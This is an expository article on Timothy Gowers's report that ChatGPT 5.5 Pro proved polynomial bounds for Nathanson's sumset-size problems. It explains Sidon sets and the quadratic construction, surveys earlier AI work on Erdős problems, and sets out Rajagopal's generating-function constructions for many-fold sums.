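# Timothy Gowers's report of PhD-level combinatorics by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

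## What Gowers reported and the background it needs

On 8 May 2026 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers published a blog post, *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, about a trial he had begun a little over a week earlier. He had given ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a large language model that OpenAI released in late April, several open questions by the number theorist Melvyn Nathanson about how many different numbers one can get by adding up elements of a finite set of integers. ChatGPT found a best-possible quadratic bound in the simplest case. Then, working from a paper by the MIT student Isaac Rajagopal, it reduced a bound in the general case from exponential to polynomial. Gowers wrote that his mathematical input was zero. The general result took the model under two hours, and he put it at the level of "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

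Gowers works mainly in combinatorics, the study of finite structures, and holds the Fields Medal, which The Decoder mentions in its headline, *Fields medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered PhD-level math research*. Nathanson has written influential textbooks, and Gowers credits him with a remarkable record of taking up problems before they become fashionable. Rajagopal spent the summer of 2025 at the Duluth REU, a research programme for undergraduates, working out which numbers of sums can occur. Gowers invited Rajagopal to write a guest section of the post about what the model had added to his ideas.

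### Counting sums

The sumset of a finite set A of integers, written A+A or 2A, is the set of all sums of two elements of A, where an element can be added to itself. For A = {0, 1, 2, 3}, the sums are the integers from 0 to 6, so the sumset has seven elements. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} also has four elements, but its sumset has ten: 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 12.

Four integers have at most ten two-fold sums, because there are only ten ways to choose two of them (four doubles and six mixed pairs). The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has only seven, because 0+2 = 1+1, 0+3 = 1+2 and 1+3 = 2+2. In general, a set of k integers has at least 2k − 1 two-fold sums and at most k(k+1)/2. Only sets with evenly spaced elements reach the minimum. A set that reaches the maximum is called a Sidon set. Two sums in a Sidon set are equal only if they add the same pair of elements, in either order.

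The same definitions work for more summands. The h-fold sumset hA contains all sums of h elements of A, again with repetition allowed. Its size is at least h(k − 1) + 1 and at most the binomial coefficient C(h+k−1, h), which counts the ways to select h elements from k with repetition when order does not matter. Sets that reach this maximum are called B_h sets, so a Sidon set is a B_2 set. The condition gets harder to meet as h grows. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} is a Sidon set but not a B_3 set, since 4+4+4 = 0+6+6. Some repeated sum was unavoidable here, because there are 20 ways to select three elements from four with repetition, but the sums all lie between 0 and 18 and so can take at most 19 values.

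The paper from which Gowers took his questions is by Nathanson (2026), *Diversity, equity, and inclusion for problems in additive number theory*. Nathanson writes R(h,k) for the set of all sizes that hA can have when A is a set of k integers. For two-fold sums of four integers every size from 7 to 10 occurs:

| Set | Number of two-fold sums | Diameter |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 7 | 3 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | 8 | 4 |
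| {0, 1, 3, 4} | 9 | 4 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} | 10 | 6 |

There are never any gaps with two summands, whatever k is, but there can be with three or more. For example, three integers can have 7, 9 or 10 three-fold sums, but not 8.

Most of this story concerns the diameter of a set, which is the difference between its largest and smallest elements. Nathanson's N(h,k) is the smallest N such that k-element subsets of {0, 1, ..., N} achieve every size in R(h,k). The sets can start at 0 because shifting a set does not change how many sums it has. The table shows that N(2,4) is at most 6. It cannot be less, because the six pairs in a four-element Sidon set must have six different distances (two equal distances would produce two equal sums), and the largest of six different positive integers is at least 6.

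### Why the kind of bound matters

Nobody expects to write down N(h,k) exactly for large sets, so the realistic aim is an upper bound. The natural way to judge one is by how fast it grows with k when h is fixed. Nathanson reports the bound N(h,k) < 4(4h)ᵏ⁻¹, which came out of work with Noah Kravitz. This is exponential in k, because each further element multiplies it by 4h. A polynomial bound, such as k⁴, grows far more slowly. With h = 4, going from 10 elements to 20 multiplies the exponential bound by about a trillion and k⁴ by 16.

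A counting argument gives a lower bound on N(h,k). A B_h set of k integers has C(h+k−1, h) distinct h-fold sums. If the set lies inside {0, 1, ..., N}, these sums all lie between 0 and hN, so hN + 1 must be at least C(h+k−1, h). For fixed h, N(h,k) therefore grows at least like kʰ. For four-fold sums of ten integers, this lower bound is 179, while the exponential upper bound is about 275 billion.

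This large discrepancy could mean that some sumset sizes require enormous integers, or that the known constructions use larger integers than necessary. Nathanson's example of a Sidon set consists of powers of 3, and its twentieth element is already above a billion. A polynomial upper bound shows that such enormous integers are unnecessary, though the exponent remains unknown.

Nathanson puts the question under the heading of computational complexity. Any value of N that works makes the search for all possible sizes finite. With a polynomial N, the search would still be slow because the number of candidate sets would be huge, but each candidate would be short to write down, with elements whose number of digits grows like log k instead of like k. The distinction between polynomial and exponential N applies only to large k, since a polynomial with a very high exponent can exceed an exponential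 for every k that anyone would try on a computer.

Nathanson explicitly asks for polynomial bounds for two-fold sums in the first problem on his list. His seventh problem, which covers general h, reads in full, "Improve these bounds."

### What language models had done before

Gowers discussed his trial in the context of earlier AI results on Erdős problems. These are more than a thousand questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and collected on a website by Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester. Gowers recalls that people could at first laugh these results off, because many of the "solutions" were already in the literature or followed very easily from known results. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* describes one such episode, in which OpenAI researchers announced that a GPT model had "found" a solution that it had located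 by searching the literature.

The models then improved, and by the spring of 2026, as Gowers understood it from colleagues closer to the work, a model had a good chance of spotting an easy argument that people had missed. Two cases show the range of such problems.

Erdős Problem 728 asks how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with side conditions to exclude trivial answers. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle proved that a + b − n can be of the order of log n infinitely often. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, describes this as the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by AI on its own, and notes the strategy's similarity to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance.

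Problem 1196 is about sets of integers, all at least x, in which no element divides another. Erdős and two co-authors conjectured in 1966 that the sum of 1/(n log n) over such a set is at most 1 plus an error that vanishes as x grows. The best proven upper bound was about 1.399. In April 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced mathematical training, got a proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026) write in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that the proof's method seems to have been overlooked in the literature since 1935.

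Gowers adds that the arguments behind clever-looking results often turn out, on closer inspection, to have precedents, so one can still take comfort in thinking that the models are only combining existing knowledge. He takes little comfort in this himself, since much respectable human mathematics does the same. Problem 728 fits the description well. Problem 1196 fits it less well, and specialists had worked on it. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved the 1.399 limit, had tried to prove the full conjecture and got stuck. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, says that the people who worked on the problem "just collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Lichtman found the model's raw proof quite poor and in need of an expert to work out what it meant, but specialists had apparently missed an easy argument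 for decades.

### ChatGPT 5.5 Pro

Gowers used the next model in this series, GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026), dated 23 April, announced GPT-5.5 for most paying ChatGPT users and GPT-5.5 Pro for those on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. Gowers said he was fortunate to have been given access.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means roughly that the system spends extra computation on each question by making several attempts in parallel before it answers. OpenAI priced Pro accordingly, charging developers six times as much as for the ordinary model: $30 rather than $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, and $180 rather than $30 per million of output.

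OpenAI reported scores of 39.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 35.4% for ordinary GPT-5.5 and 38.0% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Pro on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. By this measure, the new Pro model was only slightly ahead of the old one, which had solved problem 1196. Gowers said his experience led him to revise his view of these systems upward by a fairly large amount, but these scores give little reason to attribute that to a leap between versions. The announcement also included one result from combinatorics, Gowers's own field. An internal version of GPT-5.5, with custom software around it, had helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain kind of order has to appear in it. Gowers was using a different product, but the result was a sign that combinatorics was within the model's range.

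OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.5 Pro as its top model. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's frontier model for the hardest projects. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already been tested on 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose the problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty, and the model resolved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help.

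### Why Nathanson's paper

Gowers wanted something other than an Erdős problem for his own trial. Many papers, at least in combinatorics, introduce a fairly new quantity and list the questions it naturally raises. He reasoned that the author cannot have spent a week or two on each of so many questions, so there is a decent probability that at least some of them are not very hard. Supervisors have long valued such papers for this reason, as a source of first problems for new researchers.

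Nathanson's paper is the text of a talk he gave in New York in February 2026 and again in Florida in March. In a few pages it poses eleven numbered problems on sumset sizes and several related topics. Nathanson argues for neglected questions because time, not today's experts, will decide which ones matter. His main examples are two topics that hardly anyone once cared about. One is the question of how few different sums and products a set of integers can have. Erdős and Endre Szemerédi published a theorem on it in 1983, and eight years later Erdős wrote that the paper had nearly been forgotten, but the subject is now an active one. The other is Grigorii Freiman's work on the structure of sets with small sumsets, which Nathanson credits Gowers, among others, with using.

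Gowers was open about looking for problems that might turn out to be easy, so the trial favoured the model more than a famous conjecture would have. But it was stricter in one respect than many of the early Erdős claims, because Nathanson was still presenting these questions as open in March. A complete answer was therefore much less likely to be in an old journal for the model to find, even if the ingredients for one were.

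## Two-fold sums: from an exponential to a quadratic bound

Gowers began with sums of two elements, where every size from 2k − 1 to k(k+1)/2 occurs. Nathanson states this in Theorem 1 of his March 2026 paper and adds that k-element subsets of {0, 1, ..., 2ᵏ − 1} are enough to produce all these sizes. In Problem 1 he asks whether a polynomial could replace 2ᵏ − 1, that is, whether there are constants c and n such that, for every k, k-element subsets of {0, 1, ..., ckⁿ} produce every size.

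The theorem and the problem each have a second part about the restricted sumset, which contains only the sums of two different elements. Its size ranges from 2k − 3 to k(k−1)/2. Nathanson's sets for these sizes lie inside {0, 1, ..., 2ᵏ⁻²}, and he again asks for a polynomial bound.

ChatGPT showed that the answer is yes in both cases, with n = 2. No smaller exponent is possible.

### A progression, a point and a Sidon set

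Gowers explains that Nathanson's and ChatGPT's constructions both combine an arithmetic progression (a set of evenly spaced numbers) with a Sidon set. The progression has as few sums as possible and the Sidon set has as many as possible, so the combined set has a number of sums in between. Adding one point near the progression then adjusts the total.

The progression {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, for example, has nine sums, the integers from 0 to 8. Adding 5 as a sixth element gives only two new sums, 9 and 10, for a total of 11. If the sixth element is 6, the new sums are 9, 10 and 12. A table in Nathanson (2024), *Inverse problems for sumset sizes of finite sets of integers*, shows the total rising by one at each step, from 11 when the sixth element is 5 to 15 when it is 9. The total stays at 15 for larger values, because the sums involving the sixth element no longer overlap with those of the progression,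 and the only remaining coincidences are among the progression's own sums.

However, six integers can have up to 21 sums. To get more than 15, one has to shorten the progression and place the spare elements where they cause no coincidences, which is the purpose of the Sidon set.

Nathanson's own proof, in *Problems in additive number theory, VI* (2024), is by induction on k. For sumset sizes up to 3k − 3, he uses a progression and one extra point. For larger sizes, he takes a suitable set B with k − 1 elements and adds the number 2·max(B) + 1, which is larger than every sum of two elements of B. Adding this number to each element of the enlarged set, including the new number itself, gives k distinct new sums, so the sumset grows by exactly k elements.

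To get 150 sums from 20 integers, for instance, the induction starts with the progression from 0 to 11 and the point 18. These 13 numbers have 31 sums. It then adds 37, 75, 151, 303, 607, 1,215 and 2,431, each of which is one more than twice the number before. These seven numbers contribute 14, 15, 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 new sums, or 119 in all, which brings the total to 150.

Gowers thought, though he had not checked too carefully, that unraveling this induction effectively gives the recipe with powers of 2 as the Sidon set. The example supports this, up to a shift and a multiplier, since adding 1 to the last seven numbers gives 38, 76, 152 and so on, which are 19 times successive powers of 2. For the largest possible size, the induction produces {0, 1, 3, 7, 15, ...}, where every number is one less than a power of 2.

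The recipe also shows why no size is left out. Call the progression together with its extra point the core. If the core has n elements, the number of distinct sums can fall short of the maximum k(k+1)/2 by any amount from (n−2)(n−3)/2 to (n−1)(n−2)/2. This range ends where the range for n + 1 begins, so there are no gaps between them. With k = 6, cores of six, five, four and three elements give sizes 11 to 15, 15 to 18, 18 to 20, and 20 to 21.

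### The case of four integers

For k = 4, the recipe gives these sets:

| Set | Its two-fold sums | Number of sums |
|---|---|---|
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 0 to 6 | 7 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | 0 to 6, and 8 | 8 |
| {0, 1, 2, 5} | 0 to 7, and 10 | 9 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} | 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 | 10 |

The first three sets all contain the progression {0, 1, 2}, and their fourth element increases from 3 to 5. Increasing it further would still give nine sums, because 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 whatever the fourth element is. Getting ten sums requires breaking up the progression, as in the last set, which is a Sidon set.

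All four sets lie inside {0, 1, ..., 6}, whereas the interval in Nathanson's theorem is {0, 1, ..., 15}. His proof actually needs only the integers up to 7, because it gives the same first three sets and then {0, 1, 3, 7}. In general, the induction never goes beyond 2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1, about half the stated bound. The remaining difference, between 7 and 6, comes entirely from the choice of Sidon set. It is small for four elements, but as the number of elements grows, powers of 2 soon require a much larger interval than necessary.

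### Why the bound cannot be better than quadratic

The k(k+1)/2 sums of a Sidon set are distinct and lie among the 2N + 1 integers from 0 to 2N, so the counting argument behind the lower bound on N(h,k) shows that N is at least (k² + k − 2)/4. An upper bound with an exponent below 2 therefore cannot hold for large k.

Counting differences instead of sums doubles this lower bound. No two pairs in a Sidon set are the same distance apart, so k elements give k(k−1)/2 different positive differences, all at most N.

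The minimum diameter of a k-element Sidon set is closer to k². Erdős and Pál Turán showed in 1941 that the diameter is at least k² − 2k√k. Carter, O'Bryant and Tao lowered the coefficient 2 to 1.89 in *On the diameter and distribution of Sidon sets* (2026). For k = 28, the sum count gives a lower bound of 203, the difference count gives 378, and the 2026 bound gives 504. The exact minimum is 585, which took tens of thousands of machines more than eight years to compute. The powers of 2 in Nathanson's induction have diameter 134,217,727 for the same k.

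### Changing the Sidon set

According to Gowers, ChatGPT used a more efficient Sidon set. Mathematicians have long known of such sets. One simple construction takes an odd prime p and, for each a from 0 to p − 1, forms the number 2pa + r, where r is the remainder when a² is divided by p. For p = 5 this gives 0, 11, 24, 34 and 41.

These numbers form a Sidon set. If two elements come from a and b, their remainders add up to less than 2p, so the sum of the elements determines a + b. It also determines a² + b² up to a multiple of p, and together these fix a and b, apart from their order. The set has p elements and diameter below 2p², which is quadratic in p.

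James Singer found sets with a better constant in 1938. *On the Diameter of Finite Sidon Sets* (2023) records that, for any prime power q, these sets have k = q + 1 elements and diameter less than k² − k. For other values of k, one can take a slightly larger set and remove the extra elements, since every subset of a Sidon set is a Sidon set.

The substitution needs care because Nathanson's doubling sequence is a Sidon set in which each element is also far from all the earlier ones. A compact Sidon set may contain two elements that are only 3 apart, for example. The core usually also contains two numbers that are 3 apart, which would make two of the mixed sums (one element from the core, one from the Sidon set) equal. Multiplying every element of the Sidon set by 2k would prevent this, but the bound would then be cubic.

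A short argument keeps the bound quadratic. The core lies between 0 and 2k, so the elements of the Sidon set should be more than 2k apart. For large k, a Sidon set of 3k elements fits into an interval of length about 9k². Each positive difference occurs at most once in it, so at most 2k pairs of elements are within 2k of each other. Deleting one element from each such pair leaves at least k elements, any two of them more than 2k apart. Any elements beyond the number the construction requires can also be deleted.

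We now shift these elements to the right by slightly more than their diameter plus 2k. The sums of two core elements, the mixed sums and the sums of two Sidon elements then occupy three separate ranges. The mixed sums are all different because any two Sidon elements are further apart than any two core elements, and the sums in the third range are different by the definition of a Sidon set. Two sums can therefore be equal only if both are sums of core elements, as in Nathanson's construction, and the same count of sizes applies. The largest integer used is about 18k².

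The 20 integers with 150 sums can again consist of the integers from 0 to 11, the integer 18, and seven far-off elements that form a Sidon set. The first 13 integers have 31 sums among themselves, the seven far-off elements have 28, and there are 13 × 7 = 91 mixed sums.

The constant 18 is larger than necessary, and the new bound is smaller than the old bound of 2ᵏ − 1 only from k = 12 onwards. At k = 20, the new bound is about 7,200 and the old one is about a million.

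The order of growth of N(2,k) is therefore settled, but its exact value is not. N(2,k) is at least the smallest diameter of a k-element Sidon set, which is known exactly only up to k = 28. In July 2026, Nathanson's *A problem on sumset sizes of sets of lattice points* cited Gowers's post and still listed estimating or computing N(h,k), along with its restricted counterpart, as a problem.

### Sums of different elements

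Gowers next asked for the same improvement in the restricted case. The model managed it with no trouble, which did not surprise him, and he had it write up both results in a single note.

The recipe carries over almost unchanged here. Nathanson's induction for restricted sums adds 2·max(B) at each step, so for the largest sumset size it gives 0 followed by the powers of 2, {0, 1, 2, 4, 8, ...}. This is not a Sidon set, because 1 + 1 = 0 + 2, but restricted sums do not include 1 + 1. The set only has to be a weak Sidon set, meaning that all sums of two different elements are distinct (Ma and Tang 2026, *Largest Sidon subsets in weak Sidon sets*).

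Every Sidon set is also a weak Sidon set, so the compact sets from the unrestricted problem work here too. The core again handles the smaller sizes, with a slightly different range for the extra point. Quadratic growth is again the best possible, since k(k−1)/2 different sums must all be integers from 1 to 2N − 1.

Ma and Tang proved that every weak Sidon set contains an ordinary Sidon set with more than half of its elements, which limits how much room the weaker condition can save.

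### Why the substitution had been missed

Sidon sets are well studied. Carter and colleagues mention an annotated bibliography of them that has almost 200 entries, and an expanded version is to have more than 400. Nathanson defines them just before he states Theorem 1. He had also seen that the bound might be improvable, since he asks for polynomial bounds right after the two inductive proofs in the 2024 paper.

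Gowers suggests that using a more efficient Sidon set becomes an obvious idea only after one has redescribed the inductive construction. The Sidon set is indeed hard to see in the induction, which adds elements one at a time and never treats the sparse ones as a separate set. But one can reach a polynomial bound without redescribing anything. Nathanson makes each new element larger than every sum of two earlier ones, so the largest element at least doubles each time. This is more than the proof needs. A new element brings k new sums as long as it is not of the form b₁ + b₂ − b₃ or (b₁ + b₂)/2 for earlier elements b₁, b₂ and b₃. Fewer than k³ numbers have one of these forms, so there is always a suitable new element no larger than k³. The same induction then gives a cubic bound, which is enough to answer Nathanson's question about two-fold sums. A compact Sidon set improves the bound to quadratic.

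Habit may also have played a role. When only the number of sums matters, any Sidon set of the right size will do, and powers of a fixed number are the easiest to write down. The *Discrete Analysis* editorial introduction to Rajagopal's paper, *Possible Sizes of Sumsets*, uses powers of 3 as its example, as Nathanson does.

That introduction also makes the oversight look less deep. It credits Erdős and Szemerédi with observing that mixtures of the two extreme constructions give every size of two-fold sumset, although their 1983 paper, as Nathanson quotes it, contains only the remark that this is easy to see. But a mathematician who started from the idea of a mixture and cared about the size of the integers would probably have thought of using a compact Sidon set quite soon. The question about size had been public only since late 2024, so there is little reason to think that many people had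 tried to answer it.

The same point makes it hard to know how the model found its construction, since two routes could have led there. It may have unravelled Nathanson's induction, recognised the powers of 2 as a Sidon set and replaced them, or it may equally have ignored the induction and built a mixture from scratch. Gowers considers the first possibility and concludes that it is "very hard to say" whether the model did this.

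## Many-fold sums: the construction the model started from

Gowers next asked ChatGPT about h-fold sums for general h. He was much less optimistic this time, because the quadratic construction for two-fold sums is designed to produce a known list of sizes, and that list has gaps when there are three or more summands.

### Sizes that never occur

The smallest example is R(3,3) = {7, 9, 10}, where, as Nathanson recalls, extensive computer searches never produced an 8.

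There are ten ways to select three elements from {0, a, b] with repetition, so a set with eight sums would have to lose exactly two. It loses sums when different selections have the same total, which we call a relation. Assume 0 < a < b. Once the elements common to both selections are cancelled, one side contains only one distinct element. That element is a weighted average of the other two, so it must be a. With at most three summands on each side, the only possible relations are a + a = b + 0, a + a + a = b + 0 + 0 and a + a + a = b + b + 0.

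The relation a + a = b + 0 holds for {0, 1, 2} and its multiples. It uses only two summands, so one can add 0, a or b to both sides, which reduces the number of distinct sums from ten to seven. The relations with three summands hold for {0, 1, 3}, {0, 2, 3} and their multiples. Nothing can be added to these, so each reduces the number only to nine. No set satisfies two of these relations at once, so a set can lose only 0, 1 or 3 sums.

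Nathanson showed that the size hk − h + 2, one more than the minimum, never occurs when h and k are at least 3. Schinina (2026), in *On the Sumset of Sets of Size k*, ruled out every size from there up to hk − 1. Min Tang and Yun Xing had independently found this gap in 2021, along with two gaps at larger sizes.

Rajagopal found the whole pattern. His proof in *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* compares the number of sums with the diameter. Shift the set so that it starts at 0, divide out any common factor, and call the largest element d. All h-fold sums lie between 0 and hd, so there are at most hd + 1 of them. A 1996 theorem by Vsevolod Lev implies that there are at least k + (h−1)d, as long as d is at most 2k − 3. Each time d goes up by 1, the upper limit rises by h and the lower limit by only h − 1. The ranges therefore start out separate and gradually grow together. For four-fold sums of six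 integers they are:

| Largest element d | Fewest possible sums | Most possible sums |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 21 |
| 6 | 24 | 25 |
| 7 | 27 | 29 |
| 8 | 30 | 33 |
| 9 | 33 | 37 |

Sets with a larger d have at least 33 sums, so the sizes 22, 23 and 26 never occur. Rajagopal confirmed by computer that all other sizes from 21 to the maximum of 126 occur.

In general, when k ≥ h, the gaps have lengths h − 2, h − 3 and so on down to 1, and contain (h−1)(h−2)/2 sizes in total. Each gap starts h places after the start of the previous one. Rajagopal's main theorem is that for every h there is a threshold k_h such that, for all k above it, R(h,k) consists of every size between the minimum and the maximum except those in the gaps. For h = 3, the theorem holds for all k ≥ 3, and the only missing size is 3k − 1.

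For larger h, the threshold in Rajagopal's proof is 2 to the power 20h², which has 97 digits when h = 4. He conjectures that k > h is enough, and his computer checks agree for all cases with h + k below 12. When k is smaller relative to h, further sizes can be missing. In *A Local Classification of Four-Element Multiple Sumsets*, Jung (2026) proved one case that Rajagopal had conjectured from data, that four integers never have exactly 5h h-fold sums when h is at least 4.

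### Where the difficulty lies

Gowers at first thought the main difficulty was that no complete description of R(h,k) was known. Without a list of sizes to aim at, it seems necessary to start with a hypothetical set of k integers, known only to have t sums, and turn it into a set of small diameter with the same number of sums.

Nathanson's exponential bound comes from an argument of this kind. Nathanson (2025), in *Compression and complexity for sumset sizes in additive number theory*, begins with simple ways of shrinking a set. For example, {0, 1, 3, 20, 200} and {0, 1, 3, 20, 81} both have 65 four-fold sums, because once the largest element exceeds 4 × 20, its exact value doesn't affect the number of four-fold sums.

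For the general bound, Nathanson takes a prime p larger than the difference between any two h-fold sums and replaces each element by its remainder modulo p. Multiplying all the remainders by the same nonzero number does not change which sums coincide. There are enough multipliers that, by a pigeonhole argument, at least one brings all k remainders within roughly p to the power 1 − 1/k of 0. Treated as ordinary integers, positive or negative, these remainders form a set with the same number of sums. If the original elements were large enough, the new ones are smaller, so the elements of a set that cannot be shrunk further must lie below an exponential limit.

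This limit appears in print in two forms. Nathanson's March 2026 paper gives N(h,k) < 4(4h)ᵏ⁻¹, while Rajagopal quotes 4(8h)ᵏ⁻¹, which matches the theorem Nathanson states and proves in the 2025 paper. For four-fold sums of ten integers, the first bound is about 275 billion and the second about 141 trillion. The smaller bound is also correct. Near the end of the proof, Nathanson bounds a quantity of the form x + 1 by 2x, and the same argument without this step yields 4(4h)ᵏ⁻¹. Both bounds are exponential in k, so the choice between them does not affect the question Gowers put to ChatGPT.

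Rajagopal later explained to Gowers that not knowing R(h,k) was not the real difficulty. His theorem gives the complete list of sizes once k is large. This is enough for a polynomial bound with h fixed, because the finitely many smaller values of k affect only the constant. One can therefore build a set for each size on the list, as in the two-fold case, without dealing with an unknown set. Gowers's worry would have been reasonable before Rajagopal's paper.

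According to Rajagopal, the hard part is that the constructions become much more complicated as h grows. There are on the order of kʰ sizes to reach, so the construction needs at least that many different sets. For h = 2, two parameters are enough, because the length of the progression and the position of the extra point each have about k possible values. Rajagopal's construction for larger h has 2h − 2 parameters, most of which control sparse sets that have no counterpart in the two-fold case.

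### The smaller sizes

Rajagopal deals separately with sizes up to a small fixed fraction of kʰ. The construction relies mainly on a set B of k − 1 integers between 0 and d whose h-fold sums fill the whole interval from 0 to hd. For h = 2 and d = 100, B can consist of the integers from 0 to 10, the multiples of 10, and the integers from 90 to 100. The two-fold sums of these 29 numbers include every integer from 0 to 200.

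He then shifts B upwards by a number i between 1 and h and adds 0. If B contains enough small numbers, the h-fold sums of the new set are 0 and every integer from i to hD, where D is the new largest element, which gives hD − i + 2 sums. Raising i by 1 lowers the number of sums by 1, and raising D by 1 increases it by h, so varying both covers a long run of sizes. Near the minimum size, i cannot take all its values because B needs room for k − 1 different elements, and the sizes this rules out are exactly the missing ones.

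The integers in these sets are never larger than kʰ. The smaller sizes are therefore no obstacle to a polynomial bound.

### Joining sets in separate coordinates

The remaining sizes reach up to the maximum. For h = 3, Rajagopal uses an induction like Nathanson's. Given a set A with largest element d, he adds either 3d or 3d + 1 as a new element. If the enlarged set has k elements, it has |3A| + |2A| + k three-fold sums when the new element is 3d + 1, and one fewer when it is 3d. The new number of three-fold sums depends on the old number of two-fold sums, so the induction has to keep track of both. For h = 4, one would apparently have to control the numbers of two-, three- and four-fold sums at once, and Rajagopal could not extend the method that far.

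When h is at least 4, Rajagopal instead combines a dense set with several sparse ones. The editorial introduction to *Possible Sizes of Sumsets* describes his method as far subtler than in the two-fold case. He first has to stop the component sets from interfering with one another. For two-fold sums it was enough to place the spare elements far from the progression. His disjoint union has the same effect for any number of components. It gives each component its own coordinate, so that the elements become points in a space of several dimensions, and adds further coordinates that record which component an element came from. In a sum, these extra coordinates count how many elements came from each component, so two sums can be equal only if they use the same number of elements from each component and also agree within each component.

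This makes the sums easy to count. An h-fold sum from two components A and B uses i elements from A and h − i from B, which gives |iA| × |(h−i)B| different results for each i. The total is the sum of these products over all i from 0 to h. For example, {0, 1, 2} has three elements and five two-fold sums, while a single point has exactly one h-fold sum for every h. Their union therefore has 5 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 9 two-fold sums, where the last term comes from taking nothing from {0, 1, 2}. The set {0, 1, 2, 5} also has nine, because 5 is far enough from the other elements to act as a separate component.

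The same rule gives the coefficients when one multiplies two polynomials. Rajagopal therefore attaches to each set A its generating function,

F_A(z) = 1 + |A|z + |2A|z² + |3A|z³ + ...,

where the powers of z serve only to keep the sumset sizes in order. The generating function of a disjoint union is the product of those of its components. For {0, 1, 2} it begins 1 + 3z + 5z² + 7z³, and for a single point it begins 1 + z + z² + z³. Their product begins 1 + 4z + 9z² + 16z³, so the union has 16 three-fold sums.

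Joining ℓ single points gives the generating function 1/(1−z)^ℓ. A B_h set with ℓ elements has the same generating function up to the term in zʰ, so its elements behave in h-fold sums as if they were unrelated.

Reading the coordinates as digits in a sufficiently large base gives integers again and preserves all the sumset sizes that matter. The number of coordinates depends only on h, so if the elements of every component are polynomial in k, the final integers are too. The disjoint union therefore does not cause exponential growth by itself.

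### What the geometric series lose

The dense component resembles the core in the two-fold construction. It has b elements: the integers from 0 to b − 2 and one more point, which moves down one place at a time from h(b−2) + 1 to b − 1.

For two-fold sums this was all the adjustment one needed. For four-fold sums it is far too coarse, because two of the four elements can come from the dense component and the other two from elsewhere. Gaining or losing a single two-fold sum in the dense component can therefore change the total by an amount of the order of k². To reach the sizes in between, Rajagopal needs sparse sets that lose sums in much smaller, predictable amounts. He uses two kinds of geometric series, each with ℓ elements:

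- S = {0, 1, m, m², ..., m^(ℓ−2)}, which contains 0
- T = {1, m, m², ..., m^(ℓ−1)}, which does not

Take m = 4. Four copies of any power of 4 add up to the next power, so S satisfies the relation

4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ = 4ᵃ⁺¹ + 0 + 0 + 0.

The exponent a ranges from 0 to ℓ − 3, giving ℓ − 2 relations. These are the only relations among four-fold sums, and each reduces the number of distinct sums by exactly one. Sums of three or fewer elements do not coincide, so S is a B_3 set, but not a B_4 set when ℓ is at least 3. For example, {0, 1, 4, 16} has 35 selections of four elements but only 33 distinct four-fold sums, because 1+1+1+1 = 4+0+0+0 and 4+4+4+4 = 16+0+0+0.

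T has no 0 to fill the empty places on the right-hand side. Replacing four copies of 4ᵃ by 4ᵃ⁺¹ leaves three elements too few, and the only way to make up the number is to do the opposite exchange elsewhere, splitting some 4ᵇ⁺¹ into four copies of 4ᵇ. This takes five summands on each side:

4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵃ + 4ᵇ⁺¹ = 4ᵃ⁺¹ + 4ᵇ + 4ᵇ + 4ᵇ + 4ᵇ.

T is therefore a B_4 set, and different selections of its elements first have equal sums when one adds five elements. Each pair of different exponents a and b between 0 and ℓ − 2 gives one such relation, so there are (ℓ−1)(ℓ−2)/2 fewer distinct sums than selections. For ℓ = 4, the set {1, 4, 16, 64} has 56 selections of five elements and 53 distinct five-fold sums. One of the three coincidences is 1+1+1+1+16 = 4+4+4+4+4.

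The same holds for other values of m. S first loses sums at m summands, and the loss grows linearly with the number of elements. T first loses sums at m + 1 summands, and the loss grows quadratically.

### Leaving no size out

For four-fold sums, Rajagopal joins the dense component to S with m = 3 and m = 4 and to T with m = 2, 3 and 4. The series T with m = 4 is filler. It is a B_4 set, so it loses no four-fold sums however long it is, and shortening it makes room for more elements in the other series while the total stays at k.

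The cost of moving one element depends on where it goes:

- In S with m = 4, it adds one relation with four summands and costs exactly one sum.
- In T with m = 3, it also adds relations with four summands, but it adds one for almost every element already there.
- In S with m = 3, it adds a relation with only three summands. One can add any element of the whole set to both sides, so the cost is about k sums.
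- In T with m = 2, it adds many relations with three summands, and each of them again costs about k sums.

Suppose the sparse part has c elements in total and the dense part is of similar size or smaller. Rajagopal lets each S series grow to about c^0.9 elements and each T series, apart from the filler, to about c^0.8, so that they all remain small next to the filler. For c = 10¹⁰, the orders of magnitude are:

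| Adjustment | Largest single step | Total range |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen S with m = 4 | 1 | 10⁹ |
| Lengthen T with m = 3 | 10⁸ | 10¹⁶ |
| Lengthen S with m = 3 | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| Lengthen T with m = 2 | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Move the point in the dense part | 10²⁰ | up to the next value of b |

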